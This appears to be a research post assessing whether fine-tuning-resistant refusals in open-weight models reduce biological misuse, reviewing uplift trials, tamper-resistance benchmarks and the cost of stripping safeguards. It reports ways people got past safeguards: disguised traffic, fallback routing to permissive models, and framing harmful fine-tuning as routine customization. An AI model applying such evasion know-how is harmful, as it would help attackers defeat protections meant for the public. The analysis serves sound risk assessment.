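This arithmetic can't settle the dispute while Δp for novices, the amount by which AI help raises their chance of success, remains so uncertain. If it is zero, AI help adds no expected harm through novices, however many there are, and a single expert who gains something from it adds more.

The post accepts that there are far more potential novice attackers but argues that timing matters. People with partial expertise know what to ask and can recognize a bad answer, so a model can help them with their specific difficulties long before it can guide a beginner through the whole task. Anyone waiting for novices to succeed in experiments would miss the period when experts became more dangerous. The post adds that past attackers were often trained, and that the expected damage from each expert attempt is much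 higher.

The timing point is persuasive as advice about what to test first, but it doesn't show that experts will cause more harm in total. A smaller group can benefit earlier and still cause less harm overall. Timing does affect how useful durable refusals are at a given moment. If today's models help experts and do little for novices, durable refusals in those models are worth having mainly if they stop experts.

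### What past attackers had and lacked

Past cases partly support the claim that attackers tend to have training. Righetti cites a database of 13 people who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom appear to have had a science or engineering degree. That is well above the share in the general population, so giving everyone the same q probably understates the risk from experts. But 13 people is a small sample, and the database is less likely to include unsuccessful attempts.

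Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious movement that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the best-known example of a group with both money and training. It had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and it spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, out of a fortune of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. It still failed repeatedly to make and spread biological weapons, and turned to sarin instead.

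Aum's failures suggest that degrees and money don't replace hands-on experience with the specific task. An AI model that could diagnose its problems might have helped the group considerably, so its Δp could have been large. A durable refusal would probably not have prevented Aum from getting that help. The $50,000 removal cost in the previous section's example is less than 0.1 percent of what the group spent on weapons, and a movement that had recruited chemists could presumably have recruited a programmer.

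The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, point to a different kind of actor, the dangerous expert. US investigators blamed Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at the Army's infectious disease institute, who died before any trial. If they were right, his job gave him the training, laboratory and material he needed, and his main remaining problem was avoiding detection. AI help with the science would have added very little, so a refusal would not have prevented much, even if it resisted fine-tuning.

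Neither case involved AI, but the biological section of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five that did. All five involved working scientists, most with links to a state. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. The cases show how people with biological training reacted when a model's safeguards hindered them.

The largest case was an unauthorized platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. In May 2026 Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application to study how a virus could become more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The scientists' obstacle was access, because Anthropic doesn't offer its models where they worked. The platform's developers got around this by disguising where the traffic came from. They also built a fallback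 that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator was back within days.

A bird flu researcher in another country did less well. The researcher worked at a credible institution, probably had physical access to virus samples, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the sensitive work on its better models, so the researcher stayed on two of the weakest. Anthropic judged Claude's help to be mainly clerical. In terms of the cost model, the safeguards displaced a trained biologist to much less useful versions of Claude.

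In the remaining three cases, the safeguards barely interfered. A customer of a reseller had a leading Claude model write a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. Another researcher collected venom molecules and built software to optimize them, and said the aim was to develop painkillers. The last redesigned toxins under a national program and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic's filters let most of this through by design, because they target known weapons of mass harm and the same research can lead to medicines.

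These three cases show that making refusals harder to remove doesn't help when the model fails to recognize a request as harmful. Someone with scientific training can present such a request as ordinary research. Anthropic treats openly declared bad intentions as a sign that an actor is not very sophisticated. Novices are therefore more likely than experts to encounter refusals.

The evidence also comes from hosted models and from people one company happened to detect, so it can't show how often biologists would manage to alter an open-weight model. In the platform case, though, the virologists needed no engineering skill, because somebody else had a commercial reason to supply it.

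### Skill at doing harm and skill at altering models

The strongest reply to the objection that durable refusals stop only harmless people is that fine-tuning a model and doing biology take different skills. A biologist may be unable to fine-tune a model, and a teenager who strips refusals from models for fun may be unable to keep a cell culture alive.

How much harm a durable refusal prevents therefore depends on how often people skilled in the harmful field can also get around the refusal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people with harmful intent are skilled in the field, and AI help adds 5 percentage points to a skilled person's chance of success and 0.1 points to anyone else's. If all 1,000 get this help, the expected number of successes rises by 5 among the skilled and 0.9 among the rest, or 5.9 in total. Now suppose 200 of the 1,000 can get around the refusal, the other 800 get no AI help, and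 every successful attack does equal damage.

| Skilled people who can get around the refusal | Others who can | Share of added harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 200 of 900 | 97% |
| 20 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 80% |
| 60 of 100 | 140 of 900 | 47% |
| 100 of 100 | 100 of 900 | 14% |

The refusal stops 800 people in every row, but the share of the harm it prevents ranges from nearly all to about a seventh. In the second row, the two skills are unrelated. The objection assumes something close to the last row, where everyone able to do serious damage can also get around the refusal.

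All four percentages are too high if blocked people can instead download an altered copy, which takes neither skill. If 70 percent of them found an equally good copy, the 80 percent in the second row would fall to 24 percent.

Nobody has measured how often the two skills overlap among people with harmful intent. The overlap is probably greater than chance, since education, money and persistence help with both. Righetti makes a similar adjustment within biology, on the grounds that people who can do the hard laboratory work are probably also better than average at the practical side of an attack. Modern biology also increasingly involves programming, and the researcher who built the venom software could probably learn to fine-tune a language model. The bird flu researcher, who spent weeks on weak models, is some evidence that the overlap is far from complete. AI agents that can do the engineering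 would make a lack of engineering skill matter less.

The argument is most convincing for people acting alone, because a group needs only one member who can alter a model. If each person had an independent 10 percent chance of having the skill, a group of twenty would have about an 88 percent chance of including someone who did. A group with money can also hire someone, though hiring risks exposure. For these reasons, Aum Shinrikyo and almost any state program would fall near the bottom of the table.

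The overlap also depends on the kind of harm. Someone who can break into a company's network already works with code, rented servers and unfamiliar software, so fine-tuning would be much easier for them to pick up than for a virologist. Durable refusals should therefore stop a smaller share of capable hackers than of capable biologists. The useful skill in fraud is persuading people, which has little to do with training models, but a profitable fraud ring can pay a programmer to do the fine-tuning and needs to do so only once.

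## Experiments on models: how much money and skill it takes to remove a refusal

How much a fraud ring would have to pay a programmer to remove a model's refusals depends on how much work it takes. Researchers measure this by adding a safeguard to a model, retraining the model to undo it, and recording how much retraining it takes before harmful answers return. They also check how much ordinary ability the model loses when they add the safeguard and when they attack it. The loss from the attack matters because an attacker gains little from a model that agrees to everything but answers badly.

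Small choices in testing can change the result a great deal. Testing a model only before and after an attack can miss a point partway through at which it complies and still answers well, so *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) tracks both properties throughout the retraining. Results can also vary with the seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reran an earlier defense, RepNoise, with three different seeds. After the same attack, the three models scored 16, 44 and 37 for harmful output, where lower is better. The paper's main comparison used only the first seed, which made RepNoise look about twice as good as its average.

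### How long refusals have lasted

Tamirisa and colleagues noted in 2024 that ordinary refusals fail within a few steps of fine-tuning. Their method, TAR, rehearses attacks during training. In their first attempt, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of each simulated attack, and the attack then succeeded. They changed the training goal to keep the attacked model's predictions about hazardous text as uncertain as possible, and the resistance then lasted much longer than the 64-step rehearsals. One 1,000-step attack on the finished model made no progress after the first 200 steps.

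Tamirisa and colleagues tried 28 attacks, some lasting 5,000 steps, on a protected Llama model with eight billion weights. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25 percent, the protected model averaged 31 percent after the attacks, while an unprotected one scored about 70 percent.

But those results are about restricting knowledge. When the same researchers used TAR to protect refusals, harmful requests still succeeded 63.9 percent of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5 percent for ordinary refusal training. The protected model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten. A malicious user who gets an answer nearly two times in three can ask again after a refusal. The best-known early result on tamper resistance therefore offers little evidence that refusals can be made to survive fine-tuning.

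*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparison because TAR was expensive and delicate to train, and because two other teams had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. The original TAR paper claimed resistance to thousands of steps, but the 2025 conference version claimed only hundreds. According to Casper and colleagues, developers across the field often report that their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best ones last only several hundred steps against attacks by other teams, who have more reason to keep looking for an attack that works.

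Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TAMPERBENCH*, a common test, to make such claims comparable. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 to which other researchers had added defenses. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, and a high score required an answer to be compliant, specific and convincing.

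Each of the 21 models was vulnerable to at least one attack, and its highest harmfulness score was above 0.74. For undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters, the highest score was between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR did best among the defended models, lowering the highest score by 0.12. But it scored only about 18 percent on the general test before any attack, compared with 45 percent for the original model. The other four defenses made little difference against malicious attacks. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful.

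In a preliminary comparison of models with ordinary refusals, the larger model was no safer under the same kind of attack. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93, while its eight-billion-parameter relative reached 0.83. This gives no reason to expect refusals to become more durable as models grow.

Hossain and colleagues got a more encouraging result against a deliberately weak attack, with few training steps and very little harmful data. By tuning a defense called Booster against this attack, they reduced the harmfulness of one attacked model from 0.56 to 0.07, and of another from 0.56 to 0.41. A low-skill opportunist who made one clumsy attempt on the first model might well give up. But the tuning gave the defense an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers tested it against the same attack. Against a full-strength attack, the same defenses left harmfulness at 0.82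 or more, so better instructions would be enough to get the opportunist past them.

Defenses built against fine-tuning can also fail against cheaper changes, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues.

### Why the most durable safeguard is not a refusal

The strongest published resistance still comes from data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to hazardous biology. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a total of 300 million tokens. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9.4 percent of documents, depending on the stage of training, and even the more elaborate filter used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model.

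The 10,000 steps measure how long it takes to restore missing knowledge, not how long a refusal lasts, though people sometimes quote them as the state of the art for safeguards in general. O'Brien and colleagues skipped the post-training that normally produces refusals.

Even when a model lacks the knowledge, researchers dispute how much of its resistance is real. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the resistance largely reflects how the developer happened to represent the model's weights. They changed the representation without changing the model's behavior, and in a short attack of 293 steps the filtered model then learned its training questions about as well as the unfiltered one. On questions it had not trained on, it still scored lower, at 54 percent against the unfiltered model's 60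 percent. The result shows that a simple count of training steps can overstate how much protection a safeguard gives, though such a short attack doesn't show what would happen over 10,000 steps.

### What the computing costs

The $200 estimate in the 2026 post on open-weight safeguards was for the computing needed to undo the Deep Ignorance filter. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost nearer $50. Its estimate is based on O'Brien and colleagues' report that four fine-tuning runs took roughly 17 hours on two H200 chips. A single run therefore takes close to ten chip-hours, at about $5 each.

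A common rule of thumb gives a similar answer. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, so the attack needs

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is about ten hours on one H100 chip, or roughly $40, at the efficiency and prices Maiwald and colleagues assume elsewhere in their paper.

All these figures are for a single run by someone who already has the right data and settings, and they leave out the attacker's time. An attacker who had to search through 40 settings, as Hossain and colleagues did, might spend $2,000 at $50 a run. Maiwald and colleagues treat the 10,000-step run as enough to restore the missing knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resisting it, so a complete recovery could cost more. The questions used to measure recovery are also only a proxy for a model's ability to help with a weapon.

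No refusal has proved durable against fine-tuning, so nobody has a reliable estimate of what removing a durable one would cost. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Outside testers need several hundred steps to remove a refusal, which should cost no more on a model of similar size. Every actor in the worked example could afford that, including the opportunist with $2,000.

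### Whether bigger models are more expensive to unlock

The cost might be much higher on a frontier model, which can have hundreds of times as many parameters. Researchers have now published a few measurements of how resistance grows with model size, all for missing knowledge. If C₀ is the cost of undoing a safeguard on a model with N₀ parameters, a simple way to describe the growth is

C = C₀ · (N / N₀)ᵏ

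When k is 1, the cost rises in proportion to model size. When k is above 1, it rises faster.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models on data with viral proteins filtered out, then measured how much fine-tuning each needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size. The ranges below are for the viral sequences that took the most fine-tuning to predict as well as the unfiltered model did. Dollar figures for the two smaller models are calculated from the price the paper used for the largest.

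| Parameters | Computing needed, in 10¹⁸ operations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–$79 |

Between the first two rows k is about 1.7, and between the last two it is about 1. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, it would reach roughly $16,000 to $26,000 for a model with a trillion parameters. Most opportunists couldn't afford that, but it would be well within an organized criminal group's budget. The calculation extrapolates more than 300-fold beyond the data and assumes that language models behave like protein models, so it shows only that size could matter. Maiwald and colleagues also trained just one model for each combination of size and filter.

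With a newer method, the computing an attacker needs grows faster with model size but starts very low. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and interrupted pre-training at intervals to make the model worse at predicting some of it. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. As models grew from 113 million to about 1 billion parameters, the medical text an attacker needed to catch up with an unfiltered model rose from 0.39 million to 2.09 million tokens. With filtering alone, it stayed at around 0.1 million. Each token also takes more computing on a larger model, so the total computing rose about 49-fold for a ninefold increase in size, which makes k about 1.8.

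Training the largest model on 2.09 million tokens, though, takes less than a minute on one H100 and costs about four cents. If the same growth continued up to 100 billion parameters, the cost would still be under $200. The real cost might be somewhat higher, because Glarou and Jaggi counted an attack as successful once the model could predict medical text well enough. Even after a longer attack, their largest models still did worse than filtered ones on medical questions.

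The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are harder to retrain relative to the effort of training them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that, among language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, larger ones needed proportionally less fine-tuning to recover filtered knowledge. Among the protein models, larger ones needed proportionally more. But an attacker cares about the total cost, and on present evidence, even the growth in cost with model size most favorable to defenders wouldn't keep retraining expensive after several years of falling computing prices.

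### What a seven-figure budget buys

OpenAI studied a much richer attacker before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train an equivalent model from scratch. OpenAI played this attacker, using the system that trains its own reasoning models. After further training, gpt-oss refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general benchmarks.

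Removing the refusals was the easy part, and the people behind the hundreds of altered copies of gpt-oss presumably did it without spending millions. The large budget in OpenAI's scenario was mainly for making the model better at biology and hacking, and the results were modest. The altered model narrowly beat o3, a leading hosted model of the time, on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lost on the rest. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it was about level with o3 overall. It did worse than o3 at hacking.

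For actors with the most money and skill, then, the original model's capability was a much bigger limit than its refusals. That limit has since risen because newer open-weight models are much stronger. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that gpt-oss was still the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests run before release, so there are no comparable published tests of how much a well-funded attacker could get out of today's best open-weight models.

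We can't tell from the study how long a durable refusal would withstand such an attacker, because gpt-oss had only ordinary ones. But even a $1 million budget is more than 12,000 times the highest recovery cost in the table above. A state program or some criminal groups could easily spend that much, and nothing tested so far comes close to stopping them.

Wallace and colleagues also report that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability, even though OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology-related data in gpt-oss's pre-training and had not done this for o4-mini. Halving the data is a much milder step than removing it, which may explain why O'Brien and colleagues got such different results.

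### Skill and data

The computing may be cheap, but removing a refusal also takes some skill. An ordinary refusal requires little more than basic programming and the ability to follow published instructions. The training data is also easy to get, because examples of a model complying with requests need not contain any rare expertise.

Removing a refusal that resisted the standard attacks would take more judgement, because the attacker would have to try different approaches and recognize when one had damaged the model. When Hossain and colleagues chose settings purely to maximize harmful answers, without checking general ability, one Qwen model's score on the general test fell from 59 to 18 percent. A novice who can't tell a good answer from a bad one could be pleased with such a model because it no longer refuses, and might then waste months on its advice. Estimates of computing costs don't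 include this kind of protection, which affects low-skill opportunists most.

For viral proteins, most of the data an attacker would need to restore a model's missing knowledge is public. Practical laboratory knowledge is harder to collect, and Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether access to data would be a serious obstacle in general.

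Removing a refusal therefore takes only engineering skill, while restoring filtered knowledge also takes enough biology to know what is missing and where to find it. A model with both protections would most hinder people who work alone and have only one of these skills, although a biologist who could already supply the missing material might not need to get it from the model.

### Engineering help from AI agents

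AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, can now do much of the engineering. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much they speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved complex code for running models.

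Removing an ordinary refusal is far more routine than most research at OpenAI. The attacker needs a standard training job and someone to monitor it, which is among the things agents do best. Agents are weak at writing code to run models, but that matters less here because free software for running open-weight models already exists. An agent could probably guide someone with no machine-learning background through the whole job today.

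Agents would be less reliable against a refusal that required new research to break. An attacker can try again after a failure, though, which makes a 46 percent success rate less of an obstacle. If attempts were independent, three would give about an 84 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the true figure would be lower. OpenAI's agents also work with the company's own code and computing, and some of its researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent time in a day, which few opportunists could come close to affording.

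A state program already has engineers, so agents save it some time. A criminal group no longer has to pay a specialist or let another person in on the plan. Opportunists gain the most, because lack of engineering skill was the main thing stopping them from altering a model themselves. As agents improve, the protection a durable refusal gives will depend more and more on how much it costs to break, which is currently very little.

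### Whether a refusing agent would restore the barrier

The most capable agents are hosted models, so their providers can train them to refuse requests to remove another model's safeguards, and can close the accounts of people who keep asking. An opportunist who depended on such an agent would then have to remove the safeguards without its help.

An agent's refusal to help with harmful fine-tuning would work best against people who state their purpose openly. Fine-tuning is common, and the engineering is much the same whether a company wants a model to answer customers politely or a criminal wants it to write malware, so an attacker could describe the job as ordinary customization. They might not have to lie about the data, since Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless material also made models more willing to give harmful answers, though less so than deliberate attacks.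 An agent that refused every fine-tuning request would be useless to many legitimate customers, including the researchers who test safeguards.

An attacker can also switch to an open-weight model as the agent. If such models' refusals are easy to remove, an altered copy of last year's model can help remove the refusals from this year's. A hosted agent's refusal to help therefore restores the barrier only while hosted agents are much better at the engineering than any altered open-weight model. For ordinary fine-tuning, that advantage is probably already gone. For a refusal that took real research to break, it could last until open-weight agents caught up, and meanwhile providers would have a chance to notice who was trying.

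## Experiments on people: how much novices and experts gain from AI help

How much harm a refusal prevents depends on Δp, the risk model's term for what AI help adds to a person's chance of success. If p₀ is the chance without the help, and the help multiplies it by R, then

Δp = p₀ · (R − 1)

Tripling a 0.1% chance of success adds 0.2 percentage points, while multiplying a 20% chance by 1.5 adds 10 points. We therefore need to know the chance of success without AI help (p₀) as well as the factor by which help multiplies it (R).

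Uplift trials estimate how much AI helps by giving some participants AI and others only the internet. The difference between the groups' results is roughly the most that refusals in the tested model could withhold from people like the participants. Refusals usually withhold less, because a model that declines to discuss a dangerous virus may still explain how to keep cells alive in a dish, and a user who is refused can turn to an older model.

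### The newest trial

The most recent trial of novices tested only planning, not laboratory work. Before releasing its Beam model, the AI company Reflection had novices plan how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon, and compared how much Beam and Kimi K3 helped them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a scoring scheme, developed with influenza specialists, that covered 14 things a protocol needs to work in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift.

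The trial can't support so firm a conclusion because its sample was small and included a significant outlier. Its main comparison was also between two models, so similar scores would mostly show that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3. That comparison is still useful for judging refusals in Beam, because a novice who can get equally good help from Kimi K3 loses nothing when Beam refuses.

Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models. For now, the best evidence on what novices can do in the lab comes from experiments with models released by the summer of 2025.

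### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest such trial (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people around Boston with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. After four hours of training in how to use language models, 76 participants got the internet alone, and the other 77 also got the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

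Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no protocols, and participants had to work out which materials to request. The five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which participants had used AI.

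The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous biology content, so the participants with AI were in much the same position as an attacker who has got past a model's safeguards.

Only four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the AI group about three times in four. Active Site also gives the success rate for each task:

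| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the one for growing cells comes close. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent succeeded at growing cells with AI and 63 percent without, a significant difference. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner, and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across the last four tasks. AI seems to have helped people start and get further, though it didn't help more of them finish.

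### What the trial rules out

The main result depends on nine people, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed it. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The observed rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

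The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models are therefore unlikely to have tripled novices' success on the average task, but they may have more than doubled it or reduced it by a quarter. The estimated probability of some improvement was about 86 percent. This analysis deserves less weight than the comparison the researchers had registered in advance, because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

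Across the three core tasks, the estimate of R was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. With p₀ at 6.6 percent, that means a gain of about two percentage points, with a range from a two-point loss to a nine-point gain. Righetti, who helped run the trial, had used a ten-point gain as the threshold for concern in his bioterrorism model. The trial suggests that mid-2025 models fell short of that threshold for an average novice, though not by a wide margin.

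The average result may also be a poor guide to a would-be attacker who keeps going for months, because that person may resemble the best few participants more than the typical one. Hong and colleagues looked for groups who benefited more from AI, such as people with more biology experience or better reasoning scores, and found none. But they could check this only for the task of growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks.

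Most forecasters had expected more participants to complete the core tasks than did. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12 percent would complete the tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8 and 16 percent.

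The respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. After seeing the results, their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Of the 65 who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The trial weakened the case for worrying about novices, but few people thought it was conclusive.

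### Why knowledge tests and bench work diverge

Novices gain far more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study led by SecureBio and the company Scale AI, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5 percent for people with only the internet and just over 17 percent for people with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds.

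Novices with AI scored 28 percent on a test of practical virology, compared with 22 percent for experts who had only the internet. The novices beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't using the models as well as they could have.

One exception was a long virology design exercise, in which participants with AI did no better than those without it (53 percent with AI, 58 percent without). All participants received the key scientific paper at the outset, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI would otherwise have helped by finding it. If so, AI's help elsewhere may have come from finding relevant papers. The result is shaky because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

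Los Alamos National Laboratory tested bench work in a pilot reported in December 2025. Employees with no laboratory experience had to get bacteria to take up a gene and produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Those who had OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet seemed to do somewhat better, but with only ten participants, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between test results and lab results. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice with a failing experiment may not know which details matter, or notice when an answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Among the people with access to AI, confidence in it fell over the eight weeks, and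 two in five never uploaded a picture to the model. But using AI more didn't predict success at growing cells, so poor use of the models can't easily explain the whole gap.

Bad advice explains some of the novices' failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks for the DNA assembly task, which begins with a purely computational step, choosing the right pieces of DNA. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having asked for the correct ones, but many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their last attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41 percent.

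If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan from the start, and they had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32 percent) would have assembled the DNA, compared with 18 percent of the group without AI. This estimate is probably too high, since people who noticed bad advice may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, correcting this one mistake would give an R of about 1.8, which is within the range Hong and colleagues had not ruled out.

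Rodriguez and colleagues say 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found and cope better with badly written questions. They expect new trials could find larger gains. The forecasters were more cautious. After learning the 2025 results, they expected 7 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent if it did so in 2030. They made those predictions before the reanalysis appeared in November 2026 and might give higher figures now.

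How much the remaining barrier matters depends on which skills an attack needs. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish basic techniques from the ability to diagnose unfamiliar failures. They think people can learn the techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose failures takes years. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills. The Active Site results partly support them. More than half the novices without AI learned to grow human cells, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be much harder. But only about 6 percent of all participants completed the three core tasks, even with the laboratory and materials supplied.

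Automation could lower this barrier without making anyone more skilled. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a system in Shanghai that turns written requests into molecular biology experiments. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare the chemicals and fix some equipment failures. The demonstrations didn't involve living cells, and nobody has measured how much such a system would help a novice.

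### What trained people gain

Nearly all the evidence on experts also comes from written tasks. In 2024, OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to complete tasks involved in creating a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the pattern is consistent with trained people getting more from the same model.

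Later models produced clearer gains. In a trial reported in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhD-level training wrote a virology protocol. Those with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, a statistically significant difference. An earlier Anthropic trial found a 1.97-fold gain for experts who used Claude Opus 4.5 on a similar task.

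A better score doesn't necessarily mean a better chance of making a virus. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card, reports that nobody in the virology trial produced a complete protocol. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures (mistakes serious enough to ruin the work), compared with 6.6 for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the still older Opus 4.5. Since Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, a difference of about one failure may mean little.

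Even a flawed plan can be useful to someone able to repair it. Suppose a person has an independent chance c of noticing and fixing each critical failure. With k failures, the chance of fixing them all is

cᵏ

An expert who catches 80 percent of such mistakes would rescue a plan with 6.6 failures about 23 percent of the time, and one with 4.3 failures about 38 percent of the time. A novice who catches half of them would rescue the same plans about 1 percent and 5 percent of the time. These catch rates are invented, but they show how the same improvement in a model can multiply a novice's chances several times and still add more percentage points to an expert's.

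Expertise may help people use AI only if it is in the relevant field. In a small 2025 exercise, graduate-trained biologists made predictions about an unfamiliar kind of organism, and those with AI did slightly worse than those without it, partly because the models' false statements misled them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also suggests that uplift depends on what users already know.

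As of May 2026, nobody had published a bench trial with experienced biologists. Righetti, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices and that success in novel research is harder to define. Experts may also gain less at the bench than on written tasks. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

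AI companies have to make decisions without such trials. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced malicious actors. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reached the same conclusion about that model. These cautious judgements draw on many kinds of test but don't show that anyone could complete the work. If they are right, today's best models could already help the science graduates who accounted for most of the added risk in Righetti's model.

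### What this means for refusals

If novices gain little from a model, a refusal that stops only novices prevents little harm. If a durable refusal denied AI help to 1,000 novices, each with a stocked laboratory and eight weeks to work, about 21 fewer of them would complete the core tasks on the Active Site trial's central estimate, and about 89 fewer at the top of the interval. Very few malicious novices have such a laboratory, and carrying out an attack would require much more than completing these tasks.

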